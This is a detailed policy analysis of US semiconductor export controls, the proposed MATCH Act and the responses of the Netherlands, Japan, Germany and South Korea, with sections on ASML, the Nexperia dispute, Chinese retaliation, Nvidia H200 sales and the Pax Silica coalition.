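The foreign direct product rule can cover goods with no American parts because it depends on how a product was made. The product must result directly from certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment does. It must also be going to a country or company that the rule names. If both conditions hold, American export rules apply unless there is an exemption.

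The rule was decades old when the United States used it against Huawei in 2020. Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List a year earlier, but TSMC in Taiwan kept making Huawei-designed chips because they contained too little American content for the de minimis rule to apply. TSMC did use American machines, though, and in May 2020 BIS required a licence for Huawei-designed chips that foreign plants made with American equipment. In August it extended the requirement to chips designed by other companies if they were going to Huawei. TSMC stopped its shipments in mid-September.

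TSMC had good reasons to obey. It could not run its plants without American tools, most of its revenue came from American customers, and the Taiwanese government did not object. Even so, Huawei later obtained AI dies from TSMC, reportedly through orders that another Chinese company had placed.

In December 2024 BIS applied the same approach to chipmaking equipment. One new version of the rule covers listed types of advanced machines going to any buyer in China, and another covers a wider range of machines going to certain companies on the Entity List. Under both, a foreign machine can meet the technical condition if it contains even one chip made with American technology or equipment. Almost every chip plant in the world uses American tools, so this condition covers practically every modern machine.

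BIS exempted machines exported from a list of partner countries that included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. American toolmakers have factories in some of the excluded countries, so the new rules also restricted what they could ship to China from abroad. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands even though they still allowed some repairs and sales that American rules did not. It could revoke the exemption by issuing another rule.

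The table applies both rules to the scanner with the Californian light source, assuming that it is one of the listed types.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Is an American licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis, threshold of 25% | Controlled American parts make up 15% of the price | No |
| De minimis, threshold of zero for some scanners (October 2023) | The light source is enough | Yes for advanced plants, unless the Netherlands controls the scanner itself |
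| Foreign direct product rule for equipment (December 2024) | The scanner contains chips made with American tools | No, because the Netherlands is exempt |
| MATCH Act, if the Netherlands has not matched American controls | The light source or the chips are enough | Yes, and officials would normally refuse it |

### From review to reimposition

Two texts from April 2026 show how the MATCH Act would work. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) by 36 votes to 8.

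American officials would begin with a review that produces two lists. The first covers chokepoint machines and components, which China and a few other countries of concern cannot make in comparable quality and volume. The Senate bill sets a demanding test for removing an item. Chipmakers elsewhere would have to be as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's, and the countries of concern would have to produce enough to meet 75% of their own demand. Some equipment goes on the list automatically, including, under the Senate bill, every immersion scanner. Under the House text, officials would also have to consider components such as deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place.

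The other list covers Chinese plants that make advanced chips, as well as plants belonging to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or Chinese toolmakers. Existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's, are exempt.

Negotiations with the producing countries would start as soon as the act became law. The United States would ask each of them to require a licence for chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial. It would also ask them to restrict everything supplied to the listed plants, including servicing. Under this standard, ASML would need a licence even to sell such a plant a dry ArF scanner, and should expect a refusal.

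An ally could meet the standard without copying American law, by using other controls and licensing policies with "the same practical effect". The United States would have to tighten its own rules by the same deadline, so American firms would lose sales too.

At the deadline, officials would report to Congress on whether the allies had complied. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's chokepoint equipment and to its sales to the listed plants. It could directly claim authority over the finished machine. It could also restrict what foreign companies do with American components. Under that restriction, Cymer might need to make sure that a light source it shipped to ASML would not end up in a scanner for China.

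Servicing by foreign engineers is harder to restrict in this way. The House text suggests using General Prohibition 10, an American rule that forbids anyone from servicing an item they know is connected with an export violation. That rule would work for a scanner that reached China in breach of American rules, but it is poorly suited to one that ASML sold lawfully in 2021. To stop repairs to older machines, officials would probably need a new rule or a restriction on American spare parts.

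If an ally later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American controls on goods from that country, but would not have to. If they found that the ally had then materially weakened its controls, they would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. The House text counts lenient licensing as weakening, which would cover an ally that kept a strict list but quietly approved the sales. But Washington would first have to learn about the approvals, and governments rarely publish them.

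### How the versions differ

| | House committee text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Within 90 days | Within 60 days |
| Deadline for allies | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 60 days, once | Up to 90 days, once |
| Deadline if the act became law on 20 December 2026 | 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the extension | 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension |
| American content that brings in a foreign product | Any controlled content | Any content |
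| Companies whose plants are restricted | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers | The same, plus Huawei, Hua Hong and partners of all these companies |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The length of the deadline matters because new controls take time. Japan's rules took effect about 180 days after the understanding of late January 2023, and the Netherlands' rules about 220 days after it. Although both countries had already agreed to act, they would have missed the Senate's 150-day deadline. They would have met the House's 240-day deadline.

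The difference over American content is probably smaller than it looks. Both texts also cover foreign products containing chips that were presumably made with American technology, and few machines could fall outside that rule.

What officials have to find before they extend the controls matters more. Under the House text, they only have to list the allies that have not complied. Under the Senate bill, they have to certify, country by country, that diplomacy is exhausted and that further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to spare an ally could do so more easily under the Senate bill, by saying that talks were still going on. But the Senate bill is stricter in one place, perhaps by accident. It calls for allies to control the chokepoint equipment, but lets officials certify an ally only if it controls "all semiconductor manufacturing equipment".

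In June, the House sponsor offered a slightly softer version for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It keeps the House deadlines and expiry but tells officials to consult allies during the review. It also lets officials send their certifications to Congress confidentially, which could help an ally that is willing to refuse sales to China but unwilling to announce it.

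### The bill in early December 2026

The act's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing was already objecting to this plan in July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, are part of the same effort.

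On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, he was the last lawmaker whose consent the plan needed. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed little and that Congress might release the defence package that week.

No final text was public by 5 December, and press accounts differ on how long it gives allies. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports eight months, while *ASML Aktie* (2026), on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, reports 150 days. Eight months is consistent with the House text, and also with the Senate bill if its 150 days are extended by the full 90, to 240 days.

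The servicing rules may have changed. On 4 December the Dutch government rejected an American compromise, according to a Bloomberg report cited by tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. The compromise would have let ASML keep servicing machines already in China if it obtained American licences, while new sales remained restricted. It would have helped ASML little if officials refused every licence application.

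Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, and the president must sign it. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Congress may have voted by then.

### Whose decision is it?

The Dutch government mainly objects that each country is responsible for its own export laws. In written answers to parliament, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, explained that European rules name no target country and that officials judge each application on its merits (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). A presumption of denial for China breaks with both principles. By late November he was telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

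The practical-effect clause partly answers the sovereignty objection, since the Dutch refusals of EUV licences show that a law that names no country can produce the result Congress wants. Washington can also fairly claim a say over American components. But the clause leaves American officials to judge whether Dutch licensing is strict enough, by a standard that Congress would have set without Dutch voters' involvement. A promise to refuse every Chinese application for a 1980i would also make individual assessment a formality. The sovereignty objection is therefore stronger against the finding of compliance than against controls on American-made parts.

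An older precedent dates from June 1982, when the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology. Several European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. A court in The Hague found no basis in international law for applying the ban to Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American owner, and ordered it to honour a contract that the ban would have blocked. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

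### Can Washington enforce it?

The pipeline case suggests that American rules are weak when European governments and courts oppose them. To enforce their rules, American officials would need to know which parts a foreign machine contains and where the maker sends it, and they cannot search a factory in Veldhoven without Dutch help. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that BIS has lost many staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements with allies. Negotiating with Europe is also complicated because the EU handles trade policy as a bloc, while each member state licenses its own exports and enforces the controls.

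But ASML is more exposed to American pressure than Sensor Nederland was, because it makes light sources in California and sells machines to American chipmakers. BIS can fine it, or stop American suppliers from sending it parts, without a Dutch court's agreement. A large listed company would probably obey a clear American rule long before BIS did either, as TSMC did in 2020.

The strongest penalties would also hurt the United States. American chipmakers cannot make their best chips without ASML's EUV machines, so they would soon suffer if Washington cut off ASML's supplies. Jetten would not say whether his cabinet might use this dependence as leverage, but Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* quotes him as saying the Netherlands must be prepared for everything. The Toshiba sanctions also threatened to hurt American customers, who lobbied to soften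 them. Washington can therefore more believably threaten to stop an individual shipment than to shut ASML out altogether.

A smaller component maker with no American customers and no staff in the United States has less to fear from BIS. The House text would have BIS write to the heads of foreign toolmakers and component makers to explain the new rules and penalties. The letter would make it hard for a company to claim that it did not know the rules, but collecting a fine would still be difficult.

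### Could toolmakers remove the American parts?

A rule based on American content gives foreign firms a reason to buy less of it, and the threshold determines how much less. If American content made up 30% of the $60 million scanner's value, ASML could escape a 25% threshold by replacing just over $3 million of American parts. At a threshold of zero, it would have to replace all $18 million worth. A lower threshold therefore makes small design changes useless but raises the reward for replacing all the American parts.

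After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, the European company Thales Alenia Space developed a model that it advertised as containing none of the restricted American parts. China launched several of these satellites.

A lithography machine would be harder to redesign. Gigaphoton in Japan also makes ArF light sources, but EUV light sources come only from Cymer in California. The chip clause is a bigger obstacle, because even a toolmaker that replaced the Californian light source would have to find electronics that don't depend on American technology. The MATCH Act would therefore be hard to escape by redesign for the next several years, at least for the most advanced machines.

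The act could still damage American component makers. A foreign toolmaker choosing between two equally good valves would have one more reason to avoid the American one, even if switching did not free the machine from American rules today. Over many product generations, such choices would leave the United States with fewer parts to control. The House text's five-year expiry reduces this risk a little, though companies may well expect Congress to renew the act.

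### Does pressure damage trust?

The Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported. It called the MATCH Act coercive and warned that it would undermine trust among democratic allies, according to Handelsblatt's *Chipkonzern*. The Dutch cabinet sent its own letter a day or so later. European officials also point out that Washington has let advanced AI chips go to China while pressing its allies to sell China less equipment.

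The bill has already done some damage. The Dutch foreign minister spoke out against it during a visit to Beijing, and a joint declaration from that visit reaffirmed Dutch consultations with China on export controls, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with a strong incentive to emphasize disagreements among Western countries, but the statements it reports are public.

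The act's main Senate sponsor, Pete Ricketts, has no plans to soften it for Europe. He told Politico that he sees China as the greatest threat to Western civilisation and wants to cut off its access to the equipment, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026). The Japanese government has the impression from its talks in Congress that the sponsors may give way on some of the broader provisions. The act would also give Washington a better answer to the charge of double standards, because it would restrict American toolmakers too, and its two companion bills would tighten the rules on AI chips. CoCom's history suggests that allies tolerate American pressure more readily when Washington is strict with its own firms.

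Trust can also suffer without the act, because allies that keep selling what American firms may not sell give Washington its own grievance. American officials would have refused some of ASML's sales to Chinese companies on American lists. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says that European controls work and that "there is no leakage", which may be largely right if he means that goods do not escape European rules.

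### A president with fewer choices

amuse on X argues that the act would weaken the president as a negotiator. Current law tells him to seek matching controls from allies "to the extent possible", so he can accept half of what he asks for if the ally offers something else. The act would fix in advance what an ally must do and by when. The House text even forbids officials to use the extension to accept weaker allied controls. The newsletter's best example is the NXT:1980i. The Dutch brought that scanner under their own controls after Washington had claimed authority over it, and no act of Congress was necessary.

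The argument for setting a deadline in law is that a threat works better if the person making it cannot easily withdraw it. Trump suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce with China, so an ally might reasonably expect him to trade away equipment controls too, and decide to wait. A legal deadline makes waiting less attractive.

The two-country example from earlier can show when such a threat helps. Once country A has banned sales, B gets 3 by selling and v − 4 by joining the ban, so it joins only if v, the security benefit, is at least 7. Now A threatens to extend its controls to B's machines, and q is the chance that this succeeds. If it does, the buyer gets no machines and B gets v − 4 anyway, minus s, the cost of having another country's rules imposed on it. If B gives in to the threat instead, it pays c, the political cost of appearing to obey. B then joins if

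v ≥ 7 + (c − q × s) / (1 − q)

If there is no political damage to B either way, the threat doesn't change its decision. B loses nothing by holding out, since at worst it ends up with the ban it could have adopted itself. If q is 0.5, s is 2 and giving in does no political damage, B joins once v reaches 5. But if giving in does damage of 2, v has to reach 9, and the threat makes agreement harder than it would be without one.

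Nobody can measure c, but the Dutch cabinet raises it each time it publicly refuses. Quiet talks and confidential certifications would keep it lower, which may be why Šefčovič privately urged trade ministers to keep their tone down. This also suggests that Congress would do better to leave an ally room to present the controls as its own decision. An ally's economic losses and its view of China determine how large v has to be before any threat is made.

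### What Europe could do in return

The Dutch government has said that it will try to stop the act's implementation if it passes, according to a Reuters report carried by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *曝光機賣給誰自己不能決定 荷蘭總理批美國限制「極其不明智」*. In practice, this would mean asking the American administration not to issue the rules or not to enforce them. The administration might be sympathetic, since a European official told Politico that the White House had described the bill as Congress's idea and not something it wanted. But officials cannot simply ignore a deadline in law, and members of Congress who had pushed for the act would notice if they did.

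The Dutch also want the EU to examine its protective instruments quickly, according to an NL Times report cited in another aktiencheck.de article, *ASML Aktie* (2026). France's trade minister says all EU instruments remain available but that France will not react impulsively. The EU had adopted no countermeasure by early December. Sjoerdsma told parliament only that European law offers several ways to soften the effects of foreign laws, and would not say which instrument he had in mind (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026).

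The EU could respond with its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws on its list. The list now contains American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act. But when the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more. The EU also has a 2023 anti-coercion law, which allows it to impose tariffs and limit trade, investment or public contracts. A qualified majority of member states would first have to agree that the MATCH Act was coercion. Using this law would put pressure on the United States instead of on ASML, but it could start a wider trade dispute.

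China has a similar measure, a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. Sjoerdsma told parliament that China plans to list foreign organisations that help to carry out such laws. Dutch members of parliament have also asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts with Chinese customers, but Sjoerdsma gave no direct answer. If Europe and China both used these laws, the United States could penalise ASML for repairing a scanner, while the Netherlands and China could penalise it for refusing.

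## Why do allied governments hold back, and what would bring them in?

The Dutch cabinet opposes the MATCH Act mainly on grounds of sovereignty, but even a government that wanted to match the American controls would have to accept that its toolmakers would lose customers and that China might retaliate. The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea differ a good deal in how much they stand to lose.

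### The Netherlands

ASML's *Annual Report 2025* puts sales to customers with plants in China at €9.5 billion, or 29% of the company's total sales of €32.7 billion. This includes upgrades and servicing. Some accounts give 33%, which is China's share of machine sales alone and which TrendForce took from ASML's earnings presentation. Applying 33% to all of ASML's revenue, as some journalists do, overstates its Chinese sales by more than €1 billion.

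These two percentages imply that ASML sold about €8.1 billion of machines in China, plus roughly €1.4 billion of upgrades and servicing. None of the machines used EUV, and China accounted for about 63% of ASML's sales of non-EUV machines. The controls Washington wants would therefore fall on product lines that depend mostly on Chinese customers.

China's share has fallen since then, though it recovered to 23% of machine sales in the third quarter of 2026. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its business for the whole year. The company expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, so China's share would be worth about €9 billion. That share has fallen mainly because other customers are buying far more, as China is buying almost as much as before.

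ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15% and its operating income by 16 to 17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Upgrades and servicing in China made up about 4% of ASML's revenue in 2025, so Dassen's estimate presumably also includes lost sales of machines that Chinese plants would stop buying if ASML could not repair them.

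American toolmakers depend on China about as much as ASML does. In the 2025 fiscal year, Applied Materials earned about 30% of its revenue there, and Lam and KLA about a third each, according to their annual reports. But ASML matters much more to its home economy. Its Chinese sales equal about 0.8% of Dutch GDP, while the three American companies' combined Chinese sales equal less than 0.1% of American GDP. ASML pays much of its revenue to foreign suppliers, so the real difference is somewhat smaller. The difference still helps explain why Nicole Maes, a member of parliament for the conservative VVD, called the act disastrous for ASML "and therefore also for the Dutch economy".

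The Dutch government sees a threat from China. In Washington in June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said he shared American concerns about sensitive technology reaching military users but called "cooperation by force" undesirable (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). By November his ministry was calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

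### Japan, Germany and South Korea

Tokyo Electron earned about 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, a larger share than ASML or the American firms did. Japan would lose little in lithography, since Nikon has recently sold hardly any of the affected machines. Most of Japan's losses would come from equipment for etching, cleaning, and coating and developing photoresist.

Japan also has more reason than the Netherlands to fear China's armed forces. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China has responded with a series of trade measures, which Japanese ministers have protested for much of 2026. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said that export rules "targeting only Japan" run counter to international trade practice, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from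 China's Antidumping Measures*. Japan's government may therefore want stricter controls on China but be unwilling to provoke it further.

Germany would lose sales mostly through its suppliers. Carl Zeiss SMT, the only maker of ASML's optics, had sales of €5.0 billion in its latest reported year. Part of that came from optics for scanners that went to China, though much of it must have come from EUV optics for customers elsewhere. German machine-tool makers also sell directly to China. But Germany's largest risk is probably to its car industry, which needs cheap Chinese-packaged chips and Chinese rare earths. The German government has been quieter about the MATCH Act than the Dutch government. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticized the act. He and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis argue that selective American enforcement could erode European trust.

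South Korea has to worry about both Washington and Beijing. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips in China, in plants that need American permission to receive new equipment and Chinese goodwill to operate. China has also retaliated before. In 2017 it stopped group tours to South Korea and closed many shops of the Korean retailer Lotte after Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system. South Korea's main military worry is North Korea rather than China. Still, stricter controls would help its memory makers in one way, by holding back their Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC. In 2026 the South Korean government signed American-led declarations on supply chains, but these do not oblige it to control equipment.

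### How has China retaliated?

China has mostly used materials and parts that other countries cannot quickly replace as leverage. It mines about 60% of the world's rare earths, processes about 90% and makes 94% of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. Gallium and germanium are metals used in chips, radar and infrared optics.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came before it |
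|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, for every destination | Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Ban on exporting both metals to the United States, suspended the following November | New American chip and equipment rules, one day earlier |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths, for every destination | New American tariffs |
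| October 2025 | Block on exports of Nexperia's chips from China | The Dutch government's seizure of Nexperia |
| October 2025 | Much wider rare earth controls, now suspended until 10 January 2027 | The American affiliates rule |
| January 2026 | Controls on dual-use exports to Japan | Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan |
| February and June 2026 | Restrictions on named Japanese organisations | The same dispute |
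| September 2026 | Deposits of up to 99.2% on a Japanese chipmaking chemical | The same dispute |

Beijing announced the 2023 licences three days after the Dutch published their rule. The timing suggests that the Dutch rule prompted the licences but does not prove it, and Beijing gave national security as its reason.

China has expanded its measures against Japan in steps. In February it restricted dual-use exports to 20 defence companies, including units of Mitsubishi and NEC, according to Kyodo News. *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in June China put 20 more organisations on its control list and another 20 on a watch list. China has also imposed provisional deposits on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, which chipmakers use to form thin films, while it investigates what it says is underpricing by Japanese firms. But Japan is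 the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chip plants need, so Chinese chipmakers will bear part of the cost.

Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, trace China's quarrel with Japan to Takaichi's remarks. finanzen.at's *Aktien von Advantest, Renesas und Softbank sacken ab* (2026) reports that many observers also see China's measures as a response to Japan's part in the chip controls. Tokyo Electron's shares fell 4% on the day of that report, so investors were at least worried. Still, in none of the cases in the table did China clearly single out one ally because of its equipment controls. In 2023, when the link to those controls was closest, China applied its licensing rules to every country.

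### The fight over Nexperia

Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker that was once part of Philips, makes cheap, simple chips for car airbags, lights and power systems. Carmakers cannot easily replace these chips because they must certify any substitute first. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, and a plant in Dongguan assembled and tested about 70% of Nexperia's output.

In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, but Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia could still buy American goods until 29 September 2025, when the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to it. Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might get an exemption if it removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to court documents described in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026).

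A day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used a Cold War law to take control of the company. The government denied acting because of American pressure. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that the government feared knowledge and production would leave Europe, and that Zhang had allegedly placed large orders with another company he owned. In early October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang and handed Wingtech's shares to an administrator.

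China then blocked exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The block affected carmakers, most of which had no part in the Dutch decision. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Volkswagen and Volvo warned that factories might close.

Trump and Xi Jinping ended the worst of the dispute when they met in late October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, China suspended its new rare earth controls, and chip exports resumed. In November the Dutch government gave up its control of Nexperia as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

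But the court's measures remained in force, and the company split. Headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, and the Chinese unit ignored instructions from headquarters. At a hearing in January 2026, Zhang's lawyer disclosed that Nexperia had looked into selling its European factories to reduce the risk that the United States would blacklist it. In February the court upheld Zhang's suspension and ordered an investigation, because it had found signs that he changed the company's strategy without consulting others in the company when sanctions were coming.

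The head of the Chinese unit says it has since found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Zhang's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.12 billion, from Nexperia and others for helping to carry out the Dutch measures. In November the court-appointed officials began looking for investors, and the court ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Wingtech says these officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning a split, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

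Dutch ministers had their own reasons to distrust Zhang, so American policy was not the only cause. But the United States made a rule that put a Dutch company at risk, then traded the rule away a few weeks later in talks that did not include the Dutch. Any ally that adopts controls at America's request has to consider that this could happen again.

### Why each government waits for the others

China can punish one small country with little harm to itself. If four countries tighten their rules on the same day, China has to spread the punishment among them or give up trade with all four.

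In the earlier two-country example, a ban costs each country 4 in lost sales, and a country that keeps selling gains 3 if the other bans. Suppose China also does damage worth 6, which falls entirely on a country that bans alone but is shared equally if both do. A country that bans alone then loses 10, while a joint ban gives each country v − 7, where v is the security benefit. Let p be the probability that the other country bans. Banning pays if p × (v − 7) − (1 − p) × 10 is at least 3p, the expected gain from selling. This simplifies to

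p ≥ 10 / v

If v is 11, a country has to be 91% sure that the other will join the ban, compared with 50% in the earlier example without retaliation. Two governments can therefore keep waiting even though both would gain from a joint ban. The example assumes that China can do only a fixed amount of damage, which makes joining a group look safer than it may be. China's gallium licences, for example, put pressure on many countries at once.

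The Dutch have behaved much as this predicts. They pressed for a European approach to the first equipment controls. Early on, they also wanted to join Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, but they waited to sign until the EU was on board.

### Selling H200 chips while asking allies to give up sales

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them. The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan and incurred a 25% tariff.

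TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Tan points out that making it requires EUV machines, which the Netherlands has refused to sell to China. The Dutch gave up those sales partly to keep such chips out of China. Washington then allowed the chips to be sold to China and collected a tariff on them. The Dutch want to keep case-by-case review for scanners too, but the MATCH Act would replace it with a presumption of denial.

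The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, replied that controls should change with technology, and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also seem to have concluded that the sales could slow China's development of its own chips without giving it access to Nvidia's newest models.

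Selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them can be a consistent and sensible policy, since a scanner can keep producing chips for decades. But ASML and Nvidia defend their sales to China with much the same argument, that bans create Chinese competitors, and American officials have been readier to accept it from Nvidia. The two companies' sales there are also similar in size. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, while ASML's machine sales there in the third quarter were about €1.9 billion.

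On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. It gave no reason, but Beijing had been withholding approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that a day earlier the American government had moved to restrict chip sales to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. American policy has therefore come closer to what Washington asks of its allies. But Washington still permitted H200 sales to China when they ended, so allies have little assurance that the sales will not resume.

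### Which inducements have worked?

The best evidence that sharing intelligence persuades allies is the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for export to China, which followed an American intelligence assessment. But Washington was also pressing hard, and tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* attributes the refusal to that pressure. Refusing was also easier because no other company could take the order and ASML had plenty of other customers for EUV. An intelligence report may not be enough to stop sales of machines that earn ASML billions in China every year.

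Threats have had mixed results. After Washington claimed authority over ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i machines, the company struggled to get permits from two governments. When the Dutch took over the licensing, they copied some of the American wording. Reinette Klever, the Dutch trade minister at the time, said she had made the decision for Dutch security. American pressure may have produced the Dutch licence requirement, but it did not stop sales, since Dutch officials went on to approve roughly 120 for the 1980i.

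Licence exemptions seem to work best on governments that already agree with the controls. The Netherlands and Japan had adopted many similar controls before Washington exempted them from its rules of December 2024. South Korea, which got no exemption, has more to gain from secure American permission for its chipmakers' plants in China. Washington could offer to make that permission permanent in return for equipment controls, but it would have to be careful because Samsung and SK Hynix also supply American companies with memory.

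Governments have hardly tried compensation. If Dassen's estimate is right, replacing ASML's lost operating income under a ban would have cost about €1.8 billion to €1.9 billion in 2025, before counting suppliers or Chinese retaliation. American voters might object to paying this to a company that made a net profit of €9.6 billion. Growth elsewhere has so far helped ASML more than a subsidy could. Its sales fell by €0.7 billion in China in 2025 but rose by €5.1 billion in the rest of the world, so a ban would hurt the company less now than in 2024. Better access to American markets or research programmes could add to that growth, but no ally's equipment controls can be clearly traced to such an offer.

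The nearest precedent for a joint response to retaliation concerns rare earths. China held back shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. In 2012, Japan, the United States and the EU jointly challenged China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization. They won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas in early 2015. The challenge worked, but it took more than two years, and car factories can run out of chips in weeks.

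Under Tan's faster proposal, if China cut off one member, all the others would restrict goods that China needs, such as machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. The United States and the EU together buy more than 30% of China's exports, so China would have some reason to take the threat seriously. But Japanese toolmakers, for example, would have to give up sales because of a Dutch dispute, and each government would again be tempted to let the others act. Nobody organised such a response for Nexperia or for Japan's chemical makers. Tan also suggests that allies exchange warnings and plan for retaliation before new rules take effect, which would require much less sacrifice.

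The record suggests that Washington should offer different things to different allies. South Korea needs security for its plants in China, while Germany needs to know that its carmakers will not be left alone. The Dutch mostly want a decision they can call their own, partners who move at the same time, and a United States that follows the rules it asks others to follow. Sharing more intelligence would probably help least with Japan, which already takes the Chinese threat seriously.

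### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Seven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute. The signatories support cooperation on semiconductors, minerals, energy, software and data infrastructure, and a shared response to unfair market practices, as KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation* reports.

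The US State Department has always presented Pax Silica as an AI partnership, though some Indian commentators took it for a club that would enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as less concerned with restricting access to advanced AI than the Biden administration's policies were, and more open to deals. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said in June that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". He also announced a "Pax Pass", which would speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports. Members do not have to restrict equipment to get this modest benefit.

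On 15 November 2026 ten members went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They call protecting sensitive technologies, including components and the means of producing them, a shared task. They also plan working groups, including one on security, and reaffirm cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies". Under that wording, each government keeps its own control list and makes its own licensing decisions, so a member can sign the declaration and still approve the sale of a scanner or an etching machine to China.

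Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco, but the Netherlands and Germany did not. The Dutch had joined Pax Silica itself in June, during the visit to Washington when Sjoerdsma argued against the MATCH Act.

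## Do tighter joint controls slow China's chipmaking or speed up its own toolmakers?

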